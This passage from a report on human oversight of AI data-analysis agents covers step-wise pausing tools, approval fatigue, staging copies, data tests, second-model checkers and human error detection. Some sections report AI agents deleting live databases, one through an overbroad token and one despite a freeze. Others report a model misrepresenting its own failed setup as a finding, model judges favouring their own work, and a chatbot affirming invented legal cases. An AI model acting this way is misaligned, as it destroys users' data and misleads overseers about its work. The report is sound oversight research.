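For the shop, Phasewise might list the assumption "customer IDs have a consistent format". The owner could object only if they knew about the stray space or went looking for it. Stepwise would let the owner open the five-row joined table before the model calculated any totals.

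Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared both tools with a chat tool that solved the whole task in one go and listed its assumptions but did not let users edit them. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each tool, which gave 108 attempts. Every task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. One task asked for the most popular Korean dramas with a single genre. The AI counted "Unknown" as a genre and overlooked some implausibly high vote counts. The researchers had run each task ten times on each tool to confirm that the AI always failed.

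Participants knew that catching the AI's mistakes was their job. When they thought a result was right, they told the experimenter, who gave a hint if a problem remained. This happened 31 times.

| Result | Chat tool | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed after declaring the task finished | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Attempts not completed in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

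The differences in hints could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). The fall from 13 to 8 may still reflect a real improvement, since a study of 18 people is often too small to detect a modest one. But Stepwise also had the most unfinished attempts, and someone who runs out of time has less chance to declare a wrong result finished. Completion times did not differ significantly either.

The tools had a clearer effect on how the work felt. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise (p = 0.001) and Phasewise (p = 0.004) than with the chat tool, and found it easier to fix the AI's mistakes. They also rated checking as easier, although both of those results were right at the researchers' threshold for significance. One participant said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

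Another user felt less need to check the final result in Stepwise because they had already inspected each step. But Stepwise doesn't pause for a step the agent left out, such as a filter for cancelled orders.

### Seeing a result first

Many participants wanted to see a result before they edited anything. One complained of having to "go through all of these steps and spend so much time" first. Others found that the plan lacked the details they needed to judge it, or expected errors in the code even when the plan looked sensible. Participants also felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat tool (p = 0.008).

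Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that the AI first attempts the whole task and then offers detailed points for correction. This would suit the shop, because a first attempt takes seconds and the owner doesn't have to predict the problem. An owner who sees totals of £550 and £200 can compare them with the £1,000 in the orders table and go back to the join. However, the first attempt has to be harmless, and it may not be if the agent writes directly to a workbook other people are using.

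Participants also made heavy use of side queries, which are questions about the data that run in a separate panel and don't affect the main analysis. They ran 82 of them, about three-quarters to understand the data and its limitations. For example, the shop's owner could ask which customer IDs in the orders table are missing from the customers table and get "C03 ".

Both tools regenerated everything after an edited step, so changing an early step discarded any corrections the user had already made to later ones. One participant noticed this only after losing an edit, and others avoided changing early steps because they feared losing corrections. One participant asked for the tool to keep the later parts that the change had made invalid and highlight them, much as Wrangler marks broken steps in red.

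### When should an agent pause?

Sabouri and colleagues addressed both the timing of pauses and the fear of losing work in Pista, their spreadsheet agent for Excel. They first gave eight people a simpler version that paused after every step. Very small steps interrupted the participants' work, while large ones were hard to check. Pista therefore pauses only in two situations:

- The agent changes data or the logic of a calculation, for example by writing a formula or adding a column.
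- The agent makes a decision that affects later steps, such as summarising the data with a pivot table instead of formulas.

Pista groups each change with the minor operations it needs into one step. At each pause, it shows an explanation, the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks that formula instead of 500 highlighted values.

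Before the work starts, Pista also shows its plan and an editable list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. Dango asks clarifying questions for a similar purpose.

Suppose the shop's owner asks Pista for total sales by region. Pista might add a region column using XLOOKUP, then pause because it has written a formula. The owner sees #N/A beside order 4 and types "ignore spaces around the ID" into the edit box for that step. This intervention is lightweight because the owner corrects one step without restating the task.

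The regional totals depend on that column, so Pista would create a new branch and regenerate the later steps from the corrected step. The new branch would give £800 for the North, and the old branch, which gives £550, would remain available for comparison. If an edit doesn't affect later steps, Pista changes only the current step. A formula written to hide errors would make the problem easier to miss at the pause.

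### Does taking part beat reviewing later?

Sabouri and colleagues compared Pista with a version without these features, which made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used each version for one financial task with five requirements.

| Measure (average) | Pista | Stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
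| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |

Participants gave richer explanations (p = 0.015), covering more of the agent's steps, formulas, and reasons for its changes. This suggests that they understood the work better. They also wrote shorter prompts (p < 0.001), which supports the claim that local corrections take less effort. Fifteen of the 16 used branching, and 12 said Pista gave them a stronger sense of ownership of the result.

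Sabouri and colleagues conclude from these findings that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better ways of reviewing finished work. This conclusion is stronger than the results support. People met an average of about 2.7 of five requirements with Pista and 2.5 without it, so nearly half went unmet even when people took part. The paper reports no significant difference in the count of issues, which includes some that the tool itself flagged. The count also doesn't show what share of the errors people found, because there is no total to compare it with.

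The two groups also differed in more than timing. People using Pista saw formulas, explanations and suggested questions, while the others saw only a summary. A fairer test would add a third group that got the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished, with the same option to edit one step. If that group did as well as the Pista users, the information would explain the benefit, but if it did worse, the pauses would matter. The study didn't test an improved later review like this, so it can't rule out that one would work as well.

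Other results suggest that later review can work when people have something useful to review. With STEPS and SQLucid, people corrected an already complete database query and got more of their finished tasks right than with older tools.

Pista may also have led at least one participant to check less. They said that because they trusted it more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and called this a big deal for workplace use. Sabouri and colleagues treat the increased trust as a benefit, and several participants did say they trusted Pista more while still checking it. But if people check less and the agent is no more accurate, more errors will get through. The success rates of 0.53 and 0.50 give little reason to think the extra trust was justified.

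### Redirecting a long run

Pausing for approval at every important step is impractical when an agent works for hours or follows several lines of analysis at once. AdaLens, the timeline display by Liu and colleagues, lets the user redirect the work without stopping all of it. One AI agent plans the analysis and hands tasks to others that work in parallel.

In AdaLens, the user can steer the overall direction by clicking on a finding or a column and choosing Focus or Ignore. For findings only, the user can also choose Elaborate to ask for a deeper explanation. Each choice becomes an instruction that takes effect in the next round of planning, while tasks already under way continue. Five other commands control individual tasks: Create, Launch, Pause, Modify and Terminate. If a task is in the middle of an operation, Terminate takes effect only when that operation ends.

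In one case study, a social media analyst wanted to know what determined a score called "hot_degree" in a table of tweets. AdaLens began two tasks, one on numerical columns and one on categories and yes-or-no values. He paused both, then terminated the second and let the first continue. That task found three columns related to the score, including the number of followers. He then created a task to build a formula from them, and the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the score.

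The analyst saved time by stopping a task he considered less promising, but the run never tested whether the columns in that task mattered. Ignore carries a similar risk. If the shop's owner used it to dismiss the customer ID column as uninteresting, the agent would be less likely to investigate that column, which contains the error.

The evaluation with 12 students tested whether people could operate these controls. Nine completed the set tasks using only the written instructions, and nine chose to use Focus or Elaborate when they could explore freely. The set tasks lasted only 15 minutes in total, so the study gives little evidence about whether someone would notice a mistake three hours into a run, or redirect the agent before it did more work on bad data.

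### How often do people approve what an agent asks?

Many agents also stop to ask for permission, for example before running a command or changing a file, and the user typically sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines "approval fatigue" as people seeing so many of these prompts that they stop paying close attention. It reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of the prompts.

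Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They may reject plans more often than commands because plans are easier to judge, or simply because they want to refine them.

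Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

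People did better in an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in the main comparison group approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40%) when asked about them during the work. They may have done better because each of them saw seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one among many routine requests. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than the comparison group.

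Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the limit they had meant to set. According to the study, repeated approval doesn't necessarily show growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

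Some systems ask the user less often or allow more useful answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that work freely inside a restricted area and ask only when they need to leave it. It also describes LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets the user edit an action before approving it. With that option, the shop's owner could change the join type instead of refusing the join and explaining why.

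### A deletion that "looked logical"

Approval protects data only if the person understands what the action will do. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of an online course platform, which held two and a half years of homework and projects. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

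Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he had decided to put it on the same infrastructure as the course platform, although the agent advised him to keep the two separate. The agent managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing those it controls. The loss then happened in stages:

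1. Grigorev had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any resources, so it began creating duplicates. He noticed the long list and stopped it.
2. He asked the agent to identify and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer.
3. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's real infrastructure. Grigorev didn't notice.
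4. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's destroy command because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that this "looked logical" and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automated backups he had been relying on. AWS staff found a copy he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours later. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

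Grigorev could have stopped the command, but his reasoning for letting it run was sound for the state file he thought Terraform was using. The command's name didn't show that its target had changed. A list of the resources it was about to delete, including the course database, would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake. He now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and a program restores one every day to check that it works.

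*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Approval prompts typically show a command but not its effect, so a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss, total or partial. People are more likely to report a disaster than a file they easily restored, so the rate of permanent loss across all such mistakes is probably lower.

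### Working on a staged copy

A staging copy removes the need to judge every command in advance. The agent works on a copy, and the real data changes only when the user accepts the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this for every file an agent can reach:

1. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps the original.
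2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if a command had an unexpected effect.
3. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed.
4. The user commits the changes, which applies them to the real files, or aborts, which discards them. The agent can do neither.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, so a person would have to spot it in the final list of changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user.

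Databases have long offered something similar, called a transaction. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an agent could repair the shop's customer IDs like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET customer_id = TRIM(customer_id)
WHERE customer_id <> TRIM(customer_id);
-- PostgreSQL reports: UPDATE 1
```

The database reports that one row changed, and other users still see the old value. The owner can then enter `COMMIT` to keep the change or `ROLLBACK` to discard it. If the report were "UPDATE 6", the owner would know that something was wrong before the change became permanent.

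A staging copy protects the real data only if the agent cannot reach the original. Techzine reported that an agent at the software company PocketOS was working in a staging environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token with much broader permissions than the token's intended use required, and deleted a live database and its backups. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the hosting company later restored the data from its own backups.

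An instruction is an even weaker barrier. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". The agent had instructions not to change anything, but it could still do so. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

### What undo can and cannot repair

Version history lets the user restore an earlier state of a file after accepting a change. Programmers mostly use Git, which records changes to the files in a project. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. Git therefore often misses large data files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent with access to the project can delete.

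Going back to an earlier version can also remove good work. Suppose an agent damages the shop's orders table on Monday and the owner notices on Friday. Restoring Sunday's version would repair the damage but lose the week's new orders. If the owner has kept the original data and the code for each step, they can correct the faulty step and rerun the later steps on the current orders. This is safer than asking a model to rewrite the code for those steps, because the new code may introduce mistakes.

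Staging copies and undo buttons don't reveal silent errors. A list of changed files, like an audit trail, would show only a new report. The owner could discard the report at any time but would have no reason to. A more useful review screen would also compare the data and show that the report covers five of the six orders.

Some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password to an outsider, cannot be undone, even by restoring files. YoloFS therefore still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Asking only in these cases would also mean fewer prompts, which may help people keep reading them. The shop's agent could clean, join and total a copy of the orders without asking, then request approval before emailing the report to the shop's accountant. That request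 should include the figures "5 of 6 orders, £750 of £1,000", because the owner cannot take the report back once the accountant has used it.

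## Can tests or a second model share the checking?

A data test is a small program that checks whether a table meets a condition someone has written down. If the condition is false, the test stops the work with an error message, so a silent error becomes a visible one. For the shop's report, one line of Python is enough:

```python
assert totals.sum() == orders["amount"].sum()
```

This line requires the regional totals to add up to the total of all orders. The regions come to £750 and the orders to £1,000, so the program stops. Whoever writes the test needs to know only that every order should count towards exactly one region, and can be unaware of the stray space in "C03 " and of pandas' default join.

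### What simple tests catch

Common data tests check the number of rows and whether totals agree, keys are unique, and values fall within an allowed range or list. The table shows the results of applying one test of each kind to four faults in the shop's report. In the third fault, the original join drops order 4 but duplicates order 6, which is for the same amount.

| Test | Join drops order 4 | Left join leaves a blank region | Customer table lists C03 twice | Model labels order 3 "South" |
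|---|---|---|---|---|
| The joined table has as many rows as the orders table | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The regional totals add up to the total of all orders | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Each ID occurs once in the customer table | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Every amount is above £0 and every region is North or South | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |

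No test catches more than two of the faults, and the wrong label gets past all four, because "South" is an allowed value.

Tests like these take a fraction of a second on a small table, and the owner can run them again on next month's orders. The hard part is thinking of them. The request for "total sales by region" doesn't include a requirement that totals agree, and an owner who has never lost a row in a join may not think to add one. TEN, the tool that rebuilds tables from pasted text, uses the same rules for every table, but general rules cannot cover what is specific to one shop.

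A test can also be wrong. If the owner wanted to leave out cancelled orders, the regional totals should add up to less than the orders table's total, and the test above would block a correct report.

### Deriving tests from the request

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ViseGPT*, describe a chat tool that takes over some of the work of thinking up tests. They first interviewed eight people who used language models to write data scripts. Most ran a script on test data and looked at the output. One pointed out that a small dataset may not contain the unusual cases, while a large one produces too much output to check.

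ViseGPT works in five steps:

1. A language model writes a pandas script for the user's request.
2. The tool uses a model to extract constraints from the same request, which are conditions the data must meet. There are eight types: data type, format, range, order, missing values, uniqueness, forbidden values and relations between columns.
3. Software splits the script into steps and runs it on data that the user uploads or the tool generates. It tests the columns involved in each step. Ordinary code does the basic checks, and a model can judge conditions that are hard to write as a fixed rule.
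4. A chart appears beside the script, with a row for each step and a column for each column of data. A green rectangle marks data that passed its tests at that step, and a red one marks a failure. Clicking a rectangle opens the tests and the data, which the user can filter to see only the values that failed.
5. The user edits the tests, or attaches the results to a new message so that the model can repair the script.

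In the researchers' example, a marketing specialist has a sales table with some amounts written like "~50", meaning roughly 50. The script converts the column to numbers and turns these entries into missing values, which corrupt a running total and several other columns. The chart has red rectangles in all those columns, but the earliest is in the Amount column at step 1, so she starts there. She tells the model to remove the "~" and keep the number.

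Another red rectangle in the illustration is a false alarm. The request did not specify a date format, so the tool tested for dates that end with the year, but the script wrote dates that start with it. The specialist corrects the test and leaves the script unchanged.

For the shop, the tool might extract the conditions that amounts are numbers and that no total is negative. The wrong totals of £550 and £200 meet both. The owner would probably have to add the condition that would expose the error, which compares the result with the original orders.

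### What the ViseGPT study found

Eighteen students each repaired four AI-written scripts, with up to 15 minutes per script. Every script ran without errors but broke one of the stated requirements. The comparison tool was the same chat system without the tests and the chart. For each task, nine students used one tool and nine used the other. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of people.

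| Fault in the script | Fixed with ViseGPT (of 9) | Fixed with chat only (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the wrong length | 9 | 7 |
| Missing boundary when sorting values into groups | 9 | 3 |
| Capital and small letters treated as different | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong rounding | 8 | 1 |

The totals are 31 out of 36 with ViseGPT and 13 out of 36 with chat only. By Fisher's exact test, the gaps on the grouping task (p = 0.009) and the rounding task (p = 0.003) are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps on the other two tasks could easily be. ViseGPT's benefit is much larger than the WaitGPT and ColDeco studies found for displays that leave the user to spot the error.

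The tasks suited the tool, however, because Zhu and colleagues chose faults that appear directly in the output, such as wrong formats and out-of-range values, which the tool's tests cover. Participants also had written requirements and knew they had to find where the script departed from them. The study provides little evidence about a missing order that no requirement mentions. Three of the 18 participants worried that a script could pass every test and still contain errors.

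In the task with capital letters, a failed test did not always lead to a good repair. The script had to rank five colours, but it counted "#FF0000" and "#ff0000", two ways of writing the same red, as different colours. ViseGPT flagged ranks above 5, and all nine people noticed. Three of them worked out the cause and told the model to standardise the letters. The other six only described the symptom, which led the model to poor repairs such as keeping the first five rows, which removes the ranks above 5 but leaves the colours counted wrongly.

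An agent could "repair" the shop's report in the same way. If it scaled both totals up until they added up to £1,000, it would report about £733 for the North and £267 for the South. The test would pass even though both figures were wrong.

### Turning a choice into a test

When a request leaves a question open, such as what to do with an order that matches no customer, nothing in the code marks the place where the model settled it. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, proposes recording each choice as a "decision pin", which has three parts:

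- the open question
- an input for which two programs, written to answer the question differently, give different results
- the result that the person chose.

Mitsui's example is a function that computes the volume of a sphere. The request does not cover negative radii. For a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51, so this input requires a choice between the two programs. A radius of 3.5 would be useless because both return the same volume.

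For the shop, a pin could use two made-up orders, one for £100 from a customer in the North and one for £250 from a customer who is not in the customer table. A program that drops unmatched orders returns "North £100", while one that keeps them returns "North £100, unmatched £250". The owner picks the second result without having to read about joins. The pin can then serve as an instruction to the model and as a test of the code it writes, a test the original code would fail.

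When a task leaves a question open, models often write tests that don't check how the code answered it. Mitsui built 40 short programming tasks, each with one open question and two reference programs that answered it differently. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two programs, so no one could tell from a passing result which answer the code had adopted.

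Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to create the pins. Each found an input that separated the two reference programs in 37 of the 40 tasks. Some of these inputs were unusable or separated the programs for an unrelated reason, so one model produced valid pins for 34 tasks and the other for 36.

When used as tests, the pins agreed with the benchmark's own test on 96% to 97% of 703 newly written programs. Mitsui read the code behind all 24 disagreements and found that the pin was wrong in ten, the benchmark in ten and both in four. In those four, the program crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin counted the crash as a deliberate refusal.

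When used as instructions, the pins worked in all 210 attempts on the example they named, but this is a weak test because the model already had the answer. On other examples, pins did no worse than a written rule such as "invalid input must raise an exception", but a rule that specified which inputs it covered did as well as the pins.

Running the recorded example can still reveal a conflict between rules. In one case, a rule required keeping a number's type, so a function should accept 3.5 and return 29.75. When the models also received the rule about invalid input, along with ten others, they rejected 3.5 as invalid. Neither model found this conflict in five attempts at reading the rules, but running the example exposed it immediately.

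Mitsui dropped the claim that pins guide a model better than written rules, because the criterion set in advance required pins to win with both models and they did not. Mitsui also withdrew an early measure of false alarms, because it only repeated a check used to build the benchmark and did not show how often a pin would reject a correct program. Too few conflicts occurred to evaluate a proposal to rerun all the old pins whenever someone adds a new one. The tasks were short Python functions rather than work on tables, and no study measured how much time people would spend choosing between results.

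### Co-audit tools

Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Co-audit*, named the wider idea behind such tools. Co-audit means checking AI output with a tool, which may or may not use AI itself. The person writes a prompt, the system responds, and the person audits the response. The person may conclude that the response is right, that it is wrong, or that they asked for the wrong thing.

The paper came out of a one-day workshop at Microsoft and offers ten design principles rather than an experiment. Several have already come up in other forms, such as directing attention to the most likely errors and letting the user choose between options. Others include involving a second person and using tools built for checking human work. The last principle is that a checking tool should save people more time than it takes over an ordinary week. A test that raises false alarms every month would not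 meet that standard.

Gordon and colleagues also warned that people might rely too much on the checking tool. They recommended that it list the kinds of error it covers. In the shop's case, the message "All 4 tests passed" would lead people to trust the result more than "Row counts, totals, IDs and allowed values are correct. No test covers whether each order is in the right region."

Their first principle is not to rely on a language model alone to check itself. They give the example of a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a court filing that cited invented cases. When the lawyer asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that they were. The lawyer filed the document, and the judge imposed a fine.

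### A second model as the checker

A user can ask a model to review data work in one sentence, and some users stop after that request. In the ViseGPT study, two people using only the chat tool on the rounding task gave up after one message. The model's reply was that the script had no problems, and they saw none themselves, but the script still contained the error.

How well a model finds errors depends heavily on the instruction. Mitsui gave models the request, the tests and the finished code for ten tasks and asked where the code might differ from what the user wanted. The models named the question that the request had left open in only 4 of 30 reviews. When Mitsui asked them to look for gaps in the request, they named it in all 30, but they typically listed seven points per review, and only 17% of the points concerned that question. A model is therefore more useful for listing questions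 than for giving a verdict, as long as somebody reads the list.

Finding mistakes in a full workbook is harder, and the best model of early 2026 failed most of the repair tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 reports wrong, and a checker catches 80% of wrong reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, four wrong reports get through. But if half of the 20 come from a misreading that the checker shares, it misses those ten and catches eight of the other ten, so 12 get through.

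Different models often interpret an ambiguous request the same way, and a single model used twice does so more often. Mitsui cites a study called Orchid, which compared programs that models wrote from ambiguous requests. Two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two from different models on 57%. A checker from another company is therefore more likely to expose an ambiguous request than the same model used again, but it will still often miss the ambiguity because both models chose the same interpretation.

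Showing the second model the finished code can lead it to share more of the code's errors. Mitsui also cites research in which models that saw faulty code wrote tests that treated the faulty behaviour as correct. In the shop example, such a test might require £550 for the North. It is safer to have the second model write its tests from the request and the original data before it sees the code.

Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

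The preference extends to AI writing in general. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that when researchers at Meta asked models to compare sections of scientific papers, the models preferred AI-written versions to the experts' originals 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. The quality of prose is a matter of judgement, so the bias may be smaller when a checker only has to compare two sums. It matters more when the checker must judge whether a method was reasonable or a summary fair.

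Simple data tests remain useful even with the strongest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A test that stopped the analysis when more than, say, 5% of answers were blank would have drawn attention to the set-up. Hong and colleagues conclude that a person still has to evaluate such work and fix each mistake.

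The owner can get more from a second model by asking for evidence that is quick to confirm, rather than a general verdict such as "The report looks correct". For example, the owner can confirm "Order 4, for £250, has no matching customer" in the orders table in a few seconds, whichever model wrote it.

### Questions only the user can answer

Tests and models can find the places where a decision is needed, but the data doesn't always contain the answer. In Mitsui's tasks, both answers to the open question are reasonable, and neither is correct until someone chooses. The shop's report raises several questions of this kind:

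- Are "C03 " and "C03" the same customer, or did someone reuse an ID?
- Should an order with no known region appear in the report, and under what heading?
- Do sales include tax, refunds and cancelled orders?
- How large a discrepancy is worth stopping the report for?

A tool can make these decisions easier by computing the result both ways. If the owner sees that the North's total is £800 with one answer and £550 with the other, they know the question deserves attention. It may not if the totals differ by only £2.

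The owner also has to notice when they asked for the wrong thing, which is the third conclusion that Gordon and colleagues describe. Suppose the owner wants to decide where to hold a customer event. They receive the correct totals, £800 for the North and £200 for the South, then realise they need the number of customers in each region, which is two in the North and one in the South. Every test would have passed, because the report matched the request.

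## Can people find the errors?

People typically miss more than a third of the errors in a spreadsheet, even when they know it contains some and their only job is to find them. Researchers measured this long before language models could write formulas, by planting a known number of errors and counting how many of them people found.

### Inspecting spreadsheets before AI

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to examine a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. They then inspected it again in groups of three and found 83%. The groups found no new errors. They only pooled those their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

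If the three members had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). They found fewer because they tended to miss the same ones. A second reviewer therefore helps less than one would predict from individual detection rates, though Panko found that groups helped most with the errors that were hardest for individuals to find.

The work was also slow. Students took about 45 minutes to inspect the spreadsheet, which had only about 20 different formulas, and they did worse on longer formulas (*Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2008). An AI agent can write 20 formulas in seconds, but people find fewer errors when they inspect faster (*Thinking is Bad*, 2008).

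Later experiments gave similar results. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviewed nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, who found 60% of errors on average. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In an experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 40% of them found half of the errors, fewer than 10% found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions tend to be especially hard to detect.

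People are much better at building spreadsheets than at checking them. In 14 laboratory studies that Panko reviewed, people building spreadsheets alone made mistakes in 3.9% of cells. When an AI system builds the spreadsheet, the person is left with checking, which people do less well.

Many office workers check a spreadsheet by seeing whether the numbers look reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found no evidence that this substantially reduces errors, or that it catches the most serious ones.

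### Business users reading an AI's explanation

Many people who use AI for data work can't inspect the formulas or code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether such people could find mistakes by reading a description in English. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with university degrees and no professional experience in programming or data science.

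The participants assessed an AI system's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. One question was why sales peaked on certain dates. For each answer, they read an explanation of the methods and results but did not see the code. The researchers had corrected any explanations that misdescribed the code, so any flaw was in the approach, and a careful reader could in principle notice it.

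Virk and Liu did a lot to encourage careful reading. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently, and each of the ten missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI looked for the marketing plan that would maximise sales but considered only spending levels the company had tried before. Nobody objected, although spending more than in the past is an obvious option. Most participants also failed to notice that the explanation of the sales peaks ignored holidays, which a marketing professional should know about. Participants found explicit mistakes more often than omissions.

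Some of the participants' objections were mistaken. One participant thought the AI should use more data to test a prediction model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

The researchers then recruited 18 similar people to test two changes to the explanations. The first divided each explanation into clearly marked steps. The second added two alternatives to each step, such as a different way to measure a model's accuracy. Each participant reviewed four answers with steps alone and four with steps and alternatives.

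The steps had their clearest effect on one simple flaw. The AI was asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

| Explanation | Participants who found the pricing flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Marked steps | 8 of 9 |
| Marked steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

These differences could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the gap between paragraphs and steps. The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, people found more flaws without them, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracted from simpler problems. On four others, people found the most flaws with them, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives shown.

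The answers came from Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and a current model would probably avoid some of the flaws. That matters less than it would in a test of the model, because the study measured what people noticed. The open-ended questions are a greater limitation. Whether an analysis should have covered holidays, for example, is partly a matter of judgement, so these results are not directly comparable with the share of planted errors that people find in a spreadsheet.

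### Do experts find more?

Experience with spreadsheets helps in some studies and makes no difference in others. Panko cites a 1993 experiment by Galletta and others in which people found 56% of errors on average. Qualified accountants found slightly more than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones, though they finished sooner.

Bishop and McDaid got a different result in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008). They gave a workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students.

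| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a stated company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Wrong formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Wrong data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Spelling or other clerical error | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals were also faster, taking 28 minutes on average compared with 36. Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta's study found no such advantage because its participants rated their own expertise.

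Experts can overlook a simple mistake in a formula they understand. One formula in the workbook gave a warning when expenses exceeded 7,000, but the instructions on the sheet set the limit at 70,000. 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice. They may have understood the logic so quickly that they didn't examine the number.

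Professionals who noticed an error did not always fix it correctly. Another formula referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% fixed it and another 46% noticed the problem but replaced the formula with a wrong one.

The researchers recorded which cells each person selected. The number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. People are unlikely to find a mistake in a cell they never open, but this result doesn't prove that inspecting more cells would have helped everyone, because more capable people may have inspected more.

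None of these studies gave programmers and non-programmers the same AI-made analysis, with known errors and the code available to both. Virk and Liu had no programmers for comparison, and their participants' ability to judge the alternatives was unrelated to professional experience. In the studies of STEPS and SQLucid, which explain database queries in English, SQL experts did not do significantly better than beginners.

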